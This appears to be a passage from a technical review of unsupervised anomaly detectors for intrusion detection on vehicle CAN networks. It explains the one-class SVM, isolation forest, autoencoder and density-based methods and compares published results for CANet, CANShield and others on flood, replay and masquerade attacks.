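subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The ball has centre a and radius R, and ξᵢ now measures how far observation i lies outside it. The constant C sets the penalty for leaving observations outside. A new observation raises an alarm if ‖Φ(x) − a‖² > R². In the solution, each weight is at most C and the weights again sum to 1, so at most 1/C observations lie outside. Setting C = 1/(νn) gives the same guarantee as before.

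With a Gaussian kernel and matching settings, the plane and the ball give the same detector. This kernel has k(x, x) = 1 for every observation x, so Φ places all observations on a sphere of radius 1. The plane and the ball each cut a cap from that sphere. Reporting results for both methods under these conditions is in effect testing one method twice.

The kernel width is harder to choose than ν. A wide kernel gives a smooth boundary that may include empty space, and a narrow one fits tightly around individual observations. In ordinary classification, examples of both classes show where the boundary should run. With one class, as Tax and Duin (2001) point out, data supports the boundary from only one side, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. False alarms on normal driving can show that the boundary is too tight, but normal driving can't show that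 it is too loose.

### Counting random cuts

An isolation forest separates observations with random cuts instead of estimating density or measuring distance. To build each tree, a program takes a random sample of the training data, picks a signal at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that signal's minimum and maximum. It keeps cutting each part in the same way until the part contains a single observation or only identical ones, or the tree reaches a height limit. An observation in a sparse region usually ends up alone after far fewer cuts than one in a dense region.

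For a new observation x, let h(x) be the number of cuts between the top of a tree and the part where x ends up. If the height limit stopped the tree early, the method adds an estimate of the cuts still needed. With E[h(x)] as the average over all the trees, the anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

where n is the size of each tree's sample. The normalising constant c(n), unrelated to the kernel width, is the average path length expected for a sample of that size. It equals 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For samples of 256, a common choice, c is about 10.2. An observation that takes 4 cuts on average then scores 0.76, one that takes 12 scores 0.44, and one with exactly the expected path length scores 0.5.

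Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that isolation forests are effective at finding points that are geometrically isolated within a finite sample. But some attacks don't produce isolated points. If a masquerade attack forges a plausible speed, the observation falls among the normal ones and the forest gives it a normal score.

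Training on normal data alone also means that every cut lies within the range of that data. If the other signals are equal, a forged engine speed slightly above the highest normal value follows the same path through every tree as one a hundred times higher, so both get the same score. The Mahalanobis distance would separate them clearly.

### Copies and forecasts

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on normal data and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. For an observation with d signals x₁ to x_d, and a rebuilt version with values x̂₁ to x̂_d, the usual error is the average squared difference:

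L(x, x̂) = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The network must compress its input, because a network that can pass every value through unchanged could reproduce attacks as accurately as normal traffic. Developers hope the network will learn patterns that hold in normal driving but not in attacks.

In the speed example, a linear autoencoder that compresses each pair to one number keeps only the pair's position along the diagonal, where the two signals are equal. It rebuilds (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but turns (1.5, −1.5) into (0, 0), with an error of 2.25, against an average of 0.05 for normal pairs. These results match the Mahalanobis rule. But the autoencoder also rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, although a car travelling ten standard deviations above its average speed is plainly abnormal and the pair's squared Mahalanobis distance is about 105.

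Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder rebuilds some observations with zero error even though they lie far from the training data. If x is an observation written as a row, and the columns of the matrix V are the perpendicular, unit-length directions that the autoencoder keeps, then the rebuilt observation is xVVᵀ. For any row of numbers b, the observation a = bVᵀ is rebuilt with zero error, because VᵀV is the identity matrix and so aVVᵀ = bVᵀVVᵀ = bVᵀ = a. An attacker can make the numbers in b as large as they like, so a can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data.

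Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and Bouman and Heskes prove that these fail in this way only for a simple case where all the normal data lies on a diagonal line. In experiments, they found the same failure in small networks trained on synthetic two-dimensional data and in networks trained on real images. They also describe networks that accurately rebuild points in the gap between two clusters of normal data. For a vehicle, such a point might be a mixture of parked and moving readings that never occurs in practice. A range check on each signal would catch (10, 10) but not a mixture of individually normal values.

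A sequence model uses the order of events as well as their values. It forecasts the next observation from the last k, x̂ₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ), where f is the trained model and t counts time steps. The anomaly score is the squared size of the forecast error, ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖². The *CANet* paper (Hanselmann et al., 2019) used a predictor of this kind as a baseline for its CAN detector. For each identifier, the baseline had a separate recurrent network (one that keeps a memory of earlier inputs) to forecast the signals in the next message with that identifier. CANet itself reconstructs the current signals from a memory of all the identifiers. The paper's title calls CANet "unsupervised", but it was trained only on normal data.

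Forecasting catches sudden jumps well but can miss a slow drift, because the forged values soon become part of the history used for the next forecast. Suppose an attacker raises the reported speed by 0.1 kilometres per hour in each message, at 20 messages a second. Each step looks like gentle acceleration, but after 20 seconds the reported speed is 40 kilometres per hour too high. A replayed recording of one signal is also hard to spot, because every change in it happened on a real drive. Hanselmann and colleagues consider it mostly impossible to detect the bulk of a replay without comparing the signal with others that depend on it. Such a comparison could also expose the drift, because the engine speed would stay the same while the reported road speed climbed.

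### The hidden guess about attacks

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005) that using a rule based on the density of normal data also involves a guess about attacks. The designer first chooses a reference distribution µ (mu). Let h(x) now stand for the density of normal data at x relative to µ, so that h(x) = 5 means normal data is five times as concentrated at x as the reference. The detector flags x when h(x) ≤ τ.

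Now imagine a mixed collection of examples. A share s = 1/(1 + τ) are normal, and the rest are artificial "attacks" drawn from µ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example found at x is normal equals

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This is more than one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = τ, so the best classifier for the mixed collection accepts the same region as the density rule. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a method's classification error approaches the best possible if and only if its accepted region approaches the true high-density region.

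The Mahalanobis example shows how large the guess about attacks can be. If µ is uniform over the square where both standardised signals run from −5 to 5, then h(x) is about 36.5·exp(−D²/2), which is about 0.37 at the limit D² = 9.2. Flagging everything beyond that limit is therefore the best policy if attacks are expected to be spread evenly over the square and make up 27% of all readings. If they were expected to make up only 1%, with the same spread, the best limit would be about 16.4. If attackers preferred consistent pairs of high values, the best boundary would have a different shape, with less room at the fast end of the diagonal.

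Few designers choose µ deliberately. Steinwart and colleagues note that several popular methods, including mixtures of Gaussians and nearest-neighbour density estimates, in effect assume that µ is uniform. The one-class support vector machine has no explicit µ, but it favours regions that are small in the space its kernel creates, so choosing the kernel has a similar effect to choosing µ.

Using a uniform reference amounts to assuming that attackers pick values at random. In many of the studies that Solaas and colleagues reviewed, researchers created the test attacks this way. A detector that assumes random values has an advantage in such a test, because the attacks come from much the same distribution as the one it assumes.

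Steinwart and colleagues also studied how to recover the true labels from unlabelled traffic in which some observations are attacks. The density rule becomes the best possible classifier if µ is the real distribution of attacks and τ is twice their share of the traffic. Let π be the attack share, and let p and q be the densities of normal and attack data. Relative to the attack distribution, the density of the mixed traffic is π + (1 − π)·p(x)/q(x). This exceeds 2π exactly when (1 − π)·p(x) > π·q(x), which means that x is more likely to be normal than an attack. But a developer who knew q and π would have little need for the method. If the developer guesses them wrongly, the detector may find the low-density regions almost perfectly and still classify attacks badly.

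Steinwart and colleagues therefore object to judging anomaly detectors by their errors on a labelled benchmark. Those errors depend both on how well the method found sparse regions and on how well the guess suited that benchmark's attacks, and the second may not carry over to other benchmarks. They propose instead measuring how often a detector flags normal test data and how much of µ it accepts. They tried this with a uniform µ on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one office computer, using 12 features for each hour. A support vector machine trained to separate the real traffic from artificial samples did better than the one-class version at nearly every threshold, as did a mixture of Gaussians. The comparison needed no attack labels, but it couldn't show which detector would catch more real intrusions. They acknowledge that it may also have been unfair to the one-class machine,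 because that method was not designed around a reference distribution.

### How the choice of features changes the answer

More data or a better model wouldn't remove the need for a guess. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that a detector knows the density of the data exactly, and show that it can still rank observations in the wrong order. Their argument uses the rule for changing variables. If z = f(x) is a reversible way of rewriting a single measurement x, the densities are related by

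p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, though no information has changed.

Suppose one engineer records the gap between CAN messages in seconds, and another records the frequency, which is 1 divided by the gap. In the first engineer's data, a gap of 0.01 seconds has 20 times the probability density of a gap of 0.1 seconds. Converting to frequency multiplies each density by the square of the gap, so 10 messages a second has five times the density of 100 a second. With a suitable threshold, the two engineers would flag different messages from the same recording, even though neither made a mistake.

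Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of features can make each observation's density equal its score. If observations have at least two dimensions, a change can even swap the densities of one normal and one anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also made an image in which a few white pixels stand out against many near-black ones. A density rule flags a particular dark grey instead of the white, because the white pixels are all nearly the same colour and so are as dense as the near-black ones, which spread over many shades.

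These are worst cases. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely design features to mislead a detector, so the proofs rule out a guarantee without showing that density methods usually fail. But failures do occur with ordinary features. In earlier research, density models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, didn't recognise pictures of house numbers as outliers. One solution is to score each observation by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background distribution, because the ratio stays the same under any reversible change of features. But the designer then has to specify the background, which again requires guessing where anomalies lie.

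In *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026) trained six detectors on normal windows from the Car-Hacking dataset, describing each window by 14 statistics of timing and payload. They then repeated the experiment after rescaling each statistic x to (x − μₖ)/(σₖ + ε), where μₖ and σₖ are its normal average and standard deviation for identifier k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the detectors in one run. The elliptic envelope is a version of the Mahalanobis rule.

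| Detector | Forged engine speed, raw features | Forged engine speed, rescaled | Forged gear, raw features | Forged gear, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.000 | 0.946 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.000 | 0.893 | 0.000 | 0.955 |
| Elliptic envelope | 0.000 | 0.974 | 0.000 | 0.854 |
| Autoencoder | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.002 | 0.961 |

In most of these tests, changing the features mattered far more than changing the detector. A payload that hardly varies may be normal for one identifier and very strange for another, and a single model of all the identifiers blurs the difference. The zeros somewhat overstate the failure because they depend on the alarm threshold. With raw features, the isolation forest still gave a random engine-speed attack window a higher score than a random normal window about 86% of the time.

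The rescaling itself assumes that attackers will reuse identifiers the car already sends. A flood of messages under a new identifier has no baseline, and the isolation forest's F1 for the flood was only 0.017 after rescaling. Hegde and colleagues also found that a crude rule, which looked for an unfamiliar identifier, an unusually dominant one or a byte that never changed, scored above 0.99 on all four attacks in the dataset. The high scores in the table are therefore good evidence of how features affect detection, but weak evidence that the detectors could catch a careful attacker.

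### When attacks slip into the training data

One-class training assumes that the recordings contain no attacks. This may be untrue even of a published dataset such as OTIDS, whose attack times are doubtful.

In the speed example, suppose that a share ε of the training data consists of the forged pair (1.5, −1.5). The forged pairs shift the average towards themselves and make the ellipse wider in their direction. If D² is the squared distance under a clean model, then in a large sample the contaminated model gives

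D²(contaminated) = (1 − ε)·D² / (1 + ε·D²)

With no contamination, the forged pair scores 45. With 5% it scores about 13, which is still above the limit of 9.2. With 10% it scores 7.4, and the detector misses it. The detector would miss even a more extreme forgery, because the score can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 10%. When anomalies are numerous enough to hide one another, statisticians call the effect masking. In the related problem of swamping, anomalies distort the model so much that normal observations look anomalous.

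An autoencoder may learn to rebuild the attacks in its training data, and Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which this made the detector unusable. A one-class support vector machine has some protection, because ν allows it to leave observations outside its boundary. In one of Schölkopf and colleagues' toy examples, a few stray points in a corner had almost no influence on the boundary when ν was 0.5, but they did affect it when ν was 0.1, or when ν was 0.5 and the kernel was narrower. A high ν therefore helps only with a suitable kernel, and it causes more false alarms.

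Isolation forests limit the effect of attacks in the training data by sampling. Liu, Ting and Zhou write in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* that building each tree from a small subsample reduces both masking and swamping. If 1% of a large recording consists of attacks, a sample of 256 observations contains two or three of them on average, too few to form a dense cluster. If 20% were attacks, a typical sample would contain about 50, which could look like another normal way of driving.

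A more general remedy is to train the detector, remove the training observations with the highest scores and retrain it on the rest. In the example with 10% contamination, the forged pair scores below the alarm limit but higher than about 99% of the normal pairs. Removing the top 15% of the data would discard all the forgeries and about one in twenty of the normal pairs, and the retrained model would flag (1.5, −1.5) again. The engineer would need to set the alarm limit using untrimmed data, because the trimmed set understates how much normal driving varies.

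Trimming also discards rare but harmless driving. An emergency stop or a drive on ice may receive the highest scores in a recording, and a detector retrained without it would be more likely to raise a false alarm the next time it happens. An engineer could inspect the observations before deleting them, but that means labelling a small part of the data by hand. Trimming does not help against attacks that score as normal from the start, such as a forged speed that is consistent with the engine readings.

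Comparing vehicles may reveal some attacks already present in the training recordings. If a manufacturer trains on recordings from thousands of cars of the same model, an attack on one car makes up a tiny share of the data, and a model fitted to that car alone may differ visibly from models fitted to the others. The comparison would not work if the same malicious software had reached the whole fleet. For a first model, it is safer to use recordings from cars whose software and wiring the manufacturer has checked, driven in as many conditions as is practical.

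## How well do detectors find false commands on the vehicle's internal network?

Detectors trained only on normal CAN traffic catch some attacks almost every time, especially floods and other crude injections. They do much worse on masquerades, replays and silenced control units. A detector that works well on one car may also fail on another. Results depend heavily on whether the detector measures the timing of messages, the values they contain, or the agreement between related signals.

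### Timing, payloads and relations between signals

The simplest detectors use the timing and order of messages, not their payloads. One kind records the usual gap between messages with the same identifier. Another, the n-gram detector, records which short sequences of identifiers occur in normal traffic and flags unfamiliar ones. These detectors need little computing power and no knowledge of how the carmaker encodes its payloads.

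Suppose a control unit sends its brake message every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times a second. An attacker who adds a forged message after each genuine one raises the count to 200 and creates some very short gaps. An attacker who silences the unit brings the count to zero. In a masquerade, the attacker silences the unit and sends forged messages at the same 10-millisecond interval. The count, the gaps and the order of identifiers all stay close to normal, so a timing detector has almost no way to distinguish the attack from normal traffic. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it would flag normal traffic just as often. Koltai and colleagues call such attacks "timing-opaque".

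A payload detector compares the bytes in a message with those that the same identifier usually carries. It can catch a byte stuck at an unusual value, but a forged value within the normal range may pass. To catch that, a detector has to compare related signals. A road speed of 60 kilometres per hour is ordinary by itself but suspicious when the engine and all four wheels are turning at a rate that corresponds to 30. To evade this check, an attacker would have to forge all the related signals consistently, which probably means silencing several control units. But anyone other than the carmaker must work out how to decode the payloads before they can compare signals.

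Some researchers have instead tried to recognise a masquerade from the sender's electrical characteristics. Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *CANShield* that this is unreliable, citing an attack by Bhatia and colleagues that corrupts the voltages on the bus so that one control unit can pass for another.

### CANet: one memory for each identifier

Hanselmann and colleagues at Bosch and its subsidiary ETAS designed CANet in 2019 to compare signals that arrive under different identifiers. The bus carries one message at a time, and each message updates only a few signals, but an ordinary neural network needs a complete set of inputs. CANet handles this by keeping a separate memory for each identifier.

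Each memory is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. When a message arrives, CANet runs only the LSTM for the message's identifier and uses the output to update that identifier's part of a joint vector, so the vector always holds the latest summary of every identifier. The vector has N × h entries, where N is the total number of signals and h is a size setting.

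Three further layers turn the joint vector into an estimate of all N signals. The last layer but one has only N − 1 units, which makes it harder for the network to copy each signal straight through and encourages it to use the relations between them. If s is the set of signal values in the message that has just arrived, and ŝ is CANet's reconstruction of them, the error is

‖ŝ − s‖²

Training makes this error small on normal traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues then set each signal's limit at the 99.99th percentile of its errors on normal data held out from training. CANet raises an alarm if any signal's latest error exceeds its limit.

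CANet was tested on a real car, using 20 signals from 13 identifiers, and on the synthetic traffic that became the SynCAN dataset. Most of the attacks were simulated by overwriting a signal for a few seconds at a time. On the real car, with h set to 10, CANet flagged 91% of the attacked points when a signal jumped or froze, 70% when it drifted slowly from its true value, and 88% when it replayed an earlier recording. The baseline that forecasts each identifier separately flagged 27%, 58% and 13%, respectively.

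The replay results show the benefit of CANet's joint vector. In one synthetic example, CANet reconstructed the replayed signal and two signals that depended on it inaccurately, but its reconstruction of a fourth, unrelated signal stayed accurate. A forecaster that handles each signal separately cannot use those dependencies.

CANet flagged only 18% of the attacked points on the real car when a control unit stopped sending messages. It receives no timestamps, and a missing message doesn't update the joint vector, so the error grows only as the other signals move away from the last known values. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that a simple check of message frequency would catch this attack.

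CANet's alarm rule also suits only a small number of signals, because each signal adds false alarms. If errors in different signals were independent, 20 signals with a 0.01% false alarm rate each would produce an alarm on about 0.2% of normal data, and 300 signals would do so on about 3%. In the test on attack-free synthetic data, CANet with h = 10 wrongly flagged 1%, about five times the 0.2% expected if errors were independent. Hanselmann and colleagues wrote that a production car would need a rate of practically zero, because a false alarm might mean telling the driver to stop or visit a mechanic.

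### CANShield: traffic as a picture

Shahriar and colleagues wanted a detector that used the relations between signals without needing an LSTM for every identifier. CANShield arranges the traffic as a grid and treats the grid like an image:

1. An engineer picks the most important signals and adds others that correlate with them. CANShield puts strongly correlated signals next to each other.
2. Each new message adds a column to the grid. CANShield fills in the signals that the message contains and copies the last known value of all the others.
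3. CANShield takes three views of the grid, using every column, every fifth column and every tenth. Each view has 50 columns, so the three cover roughly the last 50, 250 and 500 messages.
4. For each view, a separate autoencoder scans the grid with small filters, compresses it and tries to rebuild it.
5. CANShield marks an entry if its error is larger than 95% of that signal's errors on normal data. It then marks a signal as suspicious if the signal has more marked entries than in 99% of normal views.
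6. The score for each view is the share of signals that are suspicious. CANShield averages the three scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a final threshold.

Suppose CANShield monitors 20 signals and finds four, five and three suspicious ones in the three views. The scores are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, and their average of 0.20 would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 0.1. But if an attack disturbed only one signal, and no others that depend on it, the average would be at most 0.05 and CANShield would miss the attack.

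In tests on SynCAN, the longer views did best on floods and silenced control units, which disturb the traffic over many messages. The shortest view did best on slow drifts and replays, and Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to its finer detail.

Combining the views improved detection more than the elaborate thresholds did. The measure of performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than randomly chosen normal data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A single autoencoder with a plain average error had a mean AUC of 0.895 across five attacks. The more detailed counting of errors raised it to 0.898, and adding the other two views raised it to 0.952.

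CANet's mean AUC on the same data was 0.951, but the two detectors have different strengths. The table shows the recall Shahriar and colleagues list for each attack, at false positive rates between 0.4% and 2.6%.

| Attack on SynCAN | Separate forecasters | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal jumps or freezes | 33.0% | 95.5% | 48.6% |
| Signal drifts slowly | 1.5% | 76.5% | 42.7% |
| Signal replays a recording | 2.0% | 90.5% | 68.9% |
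| Control unit silenced | 0.3% | 61.3% | 78.1% |
| Flood of extra messages | 64.4% | 90.1% | 98.8% |

The first three rows are masquerade attacks, and CANet was clearly better at detecting them. The comparison is not exact, because the CANet figures match those in Hanselmann and colleagues' paper, where the data were scored point by point, while Shahriar and colleagues scored CANShield on whole views of the traffic. CANShield is much smaller, using 525 kilobytes of memory against CANet's 8,718, and takes about 10 milliseconds per decision on a Raspberry Pi.

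On ROAD, CANShield's AUC was about 1.00 for all the masquerade attacks. The choice of signals partly explains this result. ROAD contains hundreds of signals, and Shahriar and colleagues built the input from the seven that the attacks had altered, plus two highly correlated signals for each. A manufacturer preparing for an unknown attack wouldn't know which signals to choose. ROAD's masquerade attacks also mostly force a signal to a fixed or extreme value, whereas CANShield did worst on SynCAN's slow drifts.

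### The same detectors on other data

Koltai and colleagues tested whether results like these hold on other datasets. They trained CANet, CANShield and three other detectors only on normal traffic and ran them in a common test framework with seven public datasets. They tested CANet and CANShield on attacks that altered signal values, using SynCAN, ROAD and CrySyS. They tested the other three detectors mainly on injected messages, using every dataset except SynCAN.

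CANet's F1 was 87.8% on SynCAN, 15.6% on ROAD and 30.8% on CrySyS. CANShield's was 86.3% on SynCAN, 65.7% on ROAD and 26.5% on CrySyS. These figures probably overstate performance in everyday use, because Koltai and colleagues picked the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the labelled test data.

The detectors failed in different ways on the two real cars, so no single adjustment to a threshold would fix both cases. Across the settings Koltai and colleagues tried on ROAD, CANet found 46% to 48% of the attacks but also flagged 22% to 27% of the normal data. On CrySyS it raised few false alarms but found less than 17% of the attacks. At its best setting on ROAD, almost all of CANShield's alarms were real, but it missed 44% of the attacks. On CrySyS it caught most attacks, but more than 80% of its alarms were false.

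Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet works poorly with the variety of signals in a real car. SynCAN has only 20 signals with similar behaviour, and the layers that combine CANet's memories may not work well with a more varied set. CANet did well on data from Bosch's own test car, so the use of real data can't fully explain the poor results. But Hanselmann and colleagues had chosen 20 physical signals from that car, each with a known dependence on at least one of the others.

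The large fall in CANShield's performance on ROAD also has more than one possible cause. Koltai and colleagues tried the longer views, found no improvement, and reported results with only the shortest one. Their figures are therefore for a reduced version of the three-view detector that Shahriar and colleagues tested. They still suggest that getting a published detector to run well on another car may take considerable work.

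The other three detectors were the n-gram detector, a one-class support vector machine and a detector based on association rules. The support vector machine uses each message's identifier, frequency and other statistics. The association-rule detector groups messages into typical vehicle states, finds states that regularly occur together and flags departures from those patterns. This table gives their F1 scores by type of attack.

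| Attack | N-grams | One-class support vector machine | Association rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40.7% | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| Random messages | 14.6% | 43.1% | 79.0% |
| Messages forged under a chosen identifier | 29.0% | 90.4% | 65.2% |
| Manipulation of a chosen signal | 36.5% | 33.8% | 69.7% |
| Diagnostic messages | 20.4% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Replay | 26.3% | 2.7% | 50.7% |
| Silenced control unit | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.5% |

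The support vector machine detected floods extremely well but was nearly useless against replays. In a replay, the attacker sends genuine messages at the wrong time, so each one has a familiar identifier and plausible contents. The association-rule detector did better, perhaps because it also checks how messages relate to the vehicle's state.

The low scores for silenced control units are more surprising, because the attack is so simple. A regular message stops arriving, and a timer for each identifier could catch that. None of the three detectors checks directly for missing messages, so a carmaker would benefit from adding such a timer to whatever detector it uses.

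The best detector varied by car. The n-gram detector had the highest F1 on the Volvo dataset that its designers had used, at 99.9%, but scored only 23.1% on a Renault Clio. The support vector machine had the highest F1 in four of the eight test settings and the association rules in three. Some of the high F1 scores mean little. On the Volvo, the support vector machine had an F1 of 97.8% but a balanced accuracy of only 56.6%. Attacks filled so much of the Volvo recordings that few of the one-second windows Koltai and colleagues used were normal.

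The clearest comparison between cars comes from the Eindhoven dataset, which contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. The association-rule detector had an F1 of 30.4% on the Opel and 88.9% on the Renault. Its balanced accuracy on the Opel was 50%, the same as guessing. Since the attacks were the same, the difference probably comes from the cars' normal traffic. Two cars are too few to tell which features of the traffic matter, but the results show that a detector that works well on one car model may fail on another.

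Koltai and colleagues also found a mistake while trying to reproduce a timing-based detector by Olufowobi and colleagues. The counts of true positives and true negatives appeared to be swapped in the published results table, which inflated the scores. Olufowobi and colleagues confirmed the inconsistency, but other researchers had already cited the work widely.

Commercial detectors have had similar trouble. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stachowski and colleagues tested products from three vendors in real cars, both moving and parked, and that none was effective against the full range of attacks.

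### Comparing each identifier with its own past

Hegde and colleagues' rescaling method addresses one reason detectors struggle with a mixture of identifiers. It turns each statistic into a residual, which measures how many standard deviations a window of messages is from the normal average for its identifier.

Suppose the shortest gap in a window of brake messages is normally 9.5 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A forged message that arrives 1 millisecond after a genuine one gives a residual of about −42. Across all the identifiers on the bus, the shortest gap might average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 200, because some messages are sent much less often. A gap of 1 millisecond is then only half a standard deviation below average, so a detector would probably ignore it.

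This kind of change raised the isolation forest's F1 for forged engine-speed messages in Car-Hacking from 0.000 to 0.992. The shortest gap was the most informative of the 14 statistics, and removing it lowered F1 by 0.236. The forged messages also repeated a constant byte, which made the payload less varied than usual. Both clues would be weaker in a careful masquerade, where the attacker keeps the normal timing and varies the payload.

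When Hegde and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds, rescaling still raised the average F1 in 21 of the 24 combinations of detector and attack on Car-Hacking, and in 30 of 36 on ROAD.

Rescaling worked poorly when an attack was not confined to one familiar identifier. For random messages in Car-Hacking, the isolation forest found 98% of the attack windows but also flagged 15% of normal ones, so only 31% of its alarms were real. The flood's identifier had no baseline, so the method used averages for the whole bus instead. The detector was then less likely to raise an alarm during the flood than during normal traffic, flagging 1.0% of flood windows and 5.5% of normal ones.

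Yet checking for unknown identifiers easily catches the flood. This check is part of the crude rule that scored above 0.99 on every attack in Car-Hacking. In Koltai and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, the association-rule detector and the support vector machine did no better, with F1 scores of 98.8% and 98.4%. A high score on Car-Hacking therefore can't show that a detector has learned how a car normally behaves.

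ROAD is a better test because its targeted attacks reuse the car's own identifiers. The isolation forest with rescaled features found nearly all the attack windows in these recordings, but it also flagged 2% to 5% of normal windows. On the engine-coolant attack it had perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.265, so about 85% of its alarms were false. The bus in ROAD carries roughly 2,300 messages a second. If the detector scores a new window after each message, as its definition implies, a 2% false positive rate is about 46 false alarms a second.

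The ROAD tests were also easier than everyday use because Hegde and colleagues calculated the normal averages from the start of each recording, before the attack began. The detector's baseline came from the same car on the same run and was sometimes only seconds old. A production detector would have to use a baseline from earlier trips, perhaps in different weather or with a different driver.

When Hegde and colleagues applied a detector calibrated on one dataset unchanged to another, it failed whichever dataset it was calibrated on. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal data, it flagged practically all of it. How well a detector transferred between individual cars depended on how many identifiers the cars shared. The Hyundai Sonata and Kia Soul share 22 identifiers, and a detector transferred between them found 94% to 98% of attacks but raised false alarms on 25% to 47% of normal windows.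 The Chevrolet Spark shares only two or three identifiers with the other cars, and the false alarm rate for transfers to or from it reached 100%.

Recalibrating on normal traffic from the new car brought F1 back to between 0.66 and 0.88 on all but one of the datasets. This is useful to a manufacturer, which can easily record normal traffic from each model, but less useful for an aftermarket device that has to work as soon as someone plugs it in. Hegde and colleagues also tried a neural network that did not use identifiers, hoping it would transfer better, but its average F1 on unfamiliar datasets was only 0.144.

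They tried once to detect floods better, by adding statistics for the whole bus over a longer period. F1 for the flood rose from 0.02 to 0.50, but the false positive rate was between 24% and 67%. The extended detector also did not reliably detect gradual, adaptive attacks.

### Results on masquerade attacks

Moriano and colleagues ran the most direct test of label-free methods on masquerades. They compared four lightweight detectors that look for changes in the correlations between signals, using about an hour of normal road driving from ROAD as the reference. They avoided deep learning because a detector in a car has limited computing power and must keep up with live network traffic.

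All four detectors calculate the correlation between every pair of signals in a short window, but they use the results differently:

- The correlation-distribution method checks whether the correlations are generally higher or lower than in the reference drive.
- The correlation-ranking method checks whether the same pairs of signals still have the strongest and weakest correlations.
- A method by Ganesan and colleagues groups related signals within the window and looks for a pair that doesn't fit its group. It doesn't use the reference drive.
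- An earlier method by Moriano and colleagues builds a tree of related signals, with the closest pairs on neighbouring branches, and compares it with the tree from the reference drive.

Moriano and colleagues tried many window lengths and many intervals between successive windows. The table shows the average AUC over these settings, with the highest AUC in brackets.

| Masquerade attack | Correlation distribution | Correlation ranking | Ganesan | Signal tree |
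|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four false wheel speeds | 0.53 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.88) | 0.49 (0.66) | 0.35 (0.60) |
| Maximum coolant temperature | 0.36 (0.68) | 0.38 (0.83) | 0.31 (0.63) | 0.66 (1.00) |
| Maximum speedometer reading | 0.44 (0.58) | 0.32 (0.40) | 0.64 (0.74) | 0.49 (0.62) |
| Reversing light forced off | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.59 (0.72) | 0.34 (0.45) | 0.61 (0.75) |
| Reversing light forced on | 0.42 (0.55) | 0.42 (0.51) | 0.49 (0.59) | 0.59 (0.69) |

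No detector worked on all five attacks. More than half of the averages are below 0.5, which means the detector in those cases usually scored normal windows higher than attack windows. One possible reason is that the reference drive took place on roads and the attacks on a rolling road. Normal driving on the rollers may have differed more from the reference drive than the attacks did.

The best scores overstate the detectors' performance because they come from the most favourable settings, which nobody could identify without labelled attacks. Some also rest on very little data. The only recording of the coolant attack lasts 26 seconds, enough for about six four-second windows. The signal tree's AUC for this attack was a perfect 1.00 when a new window began every 4 seconds, but 0.00, the worst possible score, when one began every 3.8 seconds.

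Other one-class results on masquerades are mixed. CANShield has the best result, an AUC of about 1.00 on ROAD, but it had an advantage because it monitored the attacked signals. Koltai and colleagues report much lower F1 scores for CANet and CANShield on altered signals in ROAD and CrySyS. Jiang and colleagues trained a graph-based detector without labels and reached an AUC of 0.75 on ROAD.

Hegde and colleagues report an AUC of at least 0.986 on ROAD's targeted attacks, which seems to contradict these weaker results. But ROAD includes each of these attacks both with the genuine messages and without them (a masquerade), and they don't specify which version they used. Their detector found practically every window in which the reversing light was forced on or off, even though this changes only a single bit, which should hardly affect the payload statistics. The result would be easier to explain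 if the genuine messages were still there and the forged ones produced unusually short gaps between messages. Until someone repeats the test on recordings known to be masquerades, the result is weak evidence that the method can detect them.

To detect masquerades, Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026), in *Phantom of the Masquerade*, trained a graph neural network on labelled examples from the same ROAD recordings. The network represents each window of traffic as a graph in which points are identifiers and lines show which identifier follows which. It also receives the average and standard deviation of each signal. Its mean AUC was 0.999 for the false wheel speeds, 0.988 for the speedometer, 0.913 and 0.888 for the reversing light forced off and on, and 0.831 for the coolant temperature. The traffic therefore contains the information needed to catch most of these attacks, even though the correlation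 methods often missed them. However, the network had an easier task because it trained on the first 70% of each recording and was tested on the same attack in the rest.

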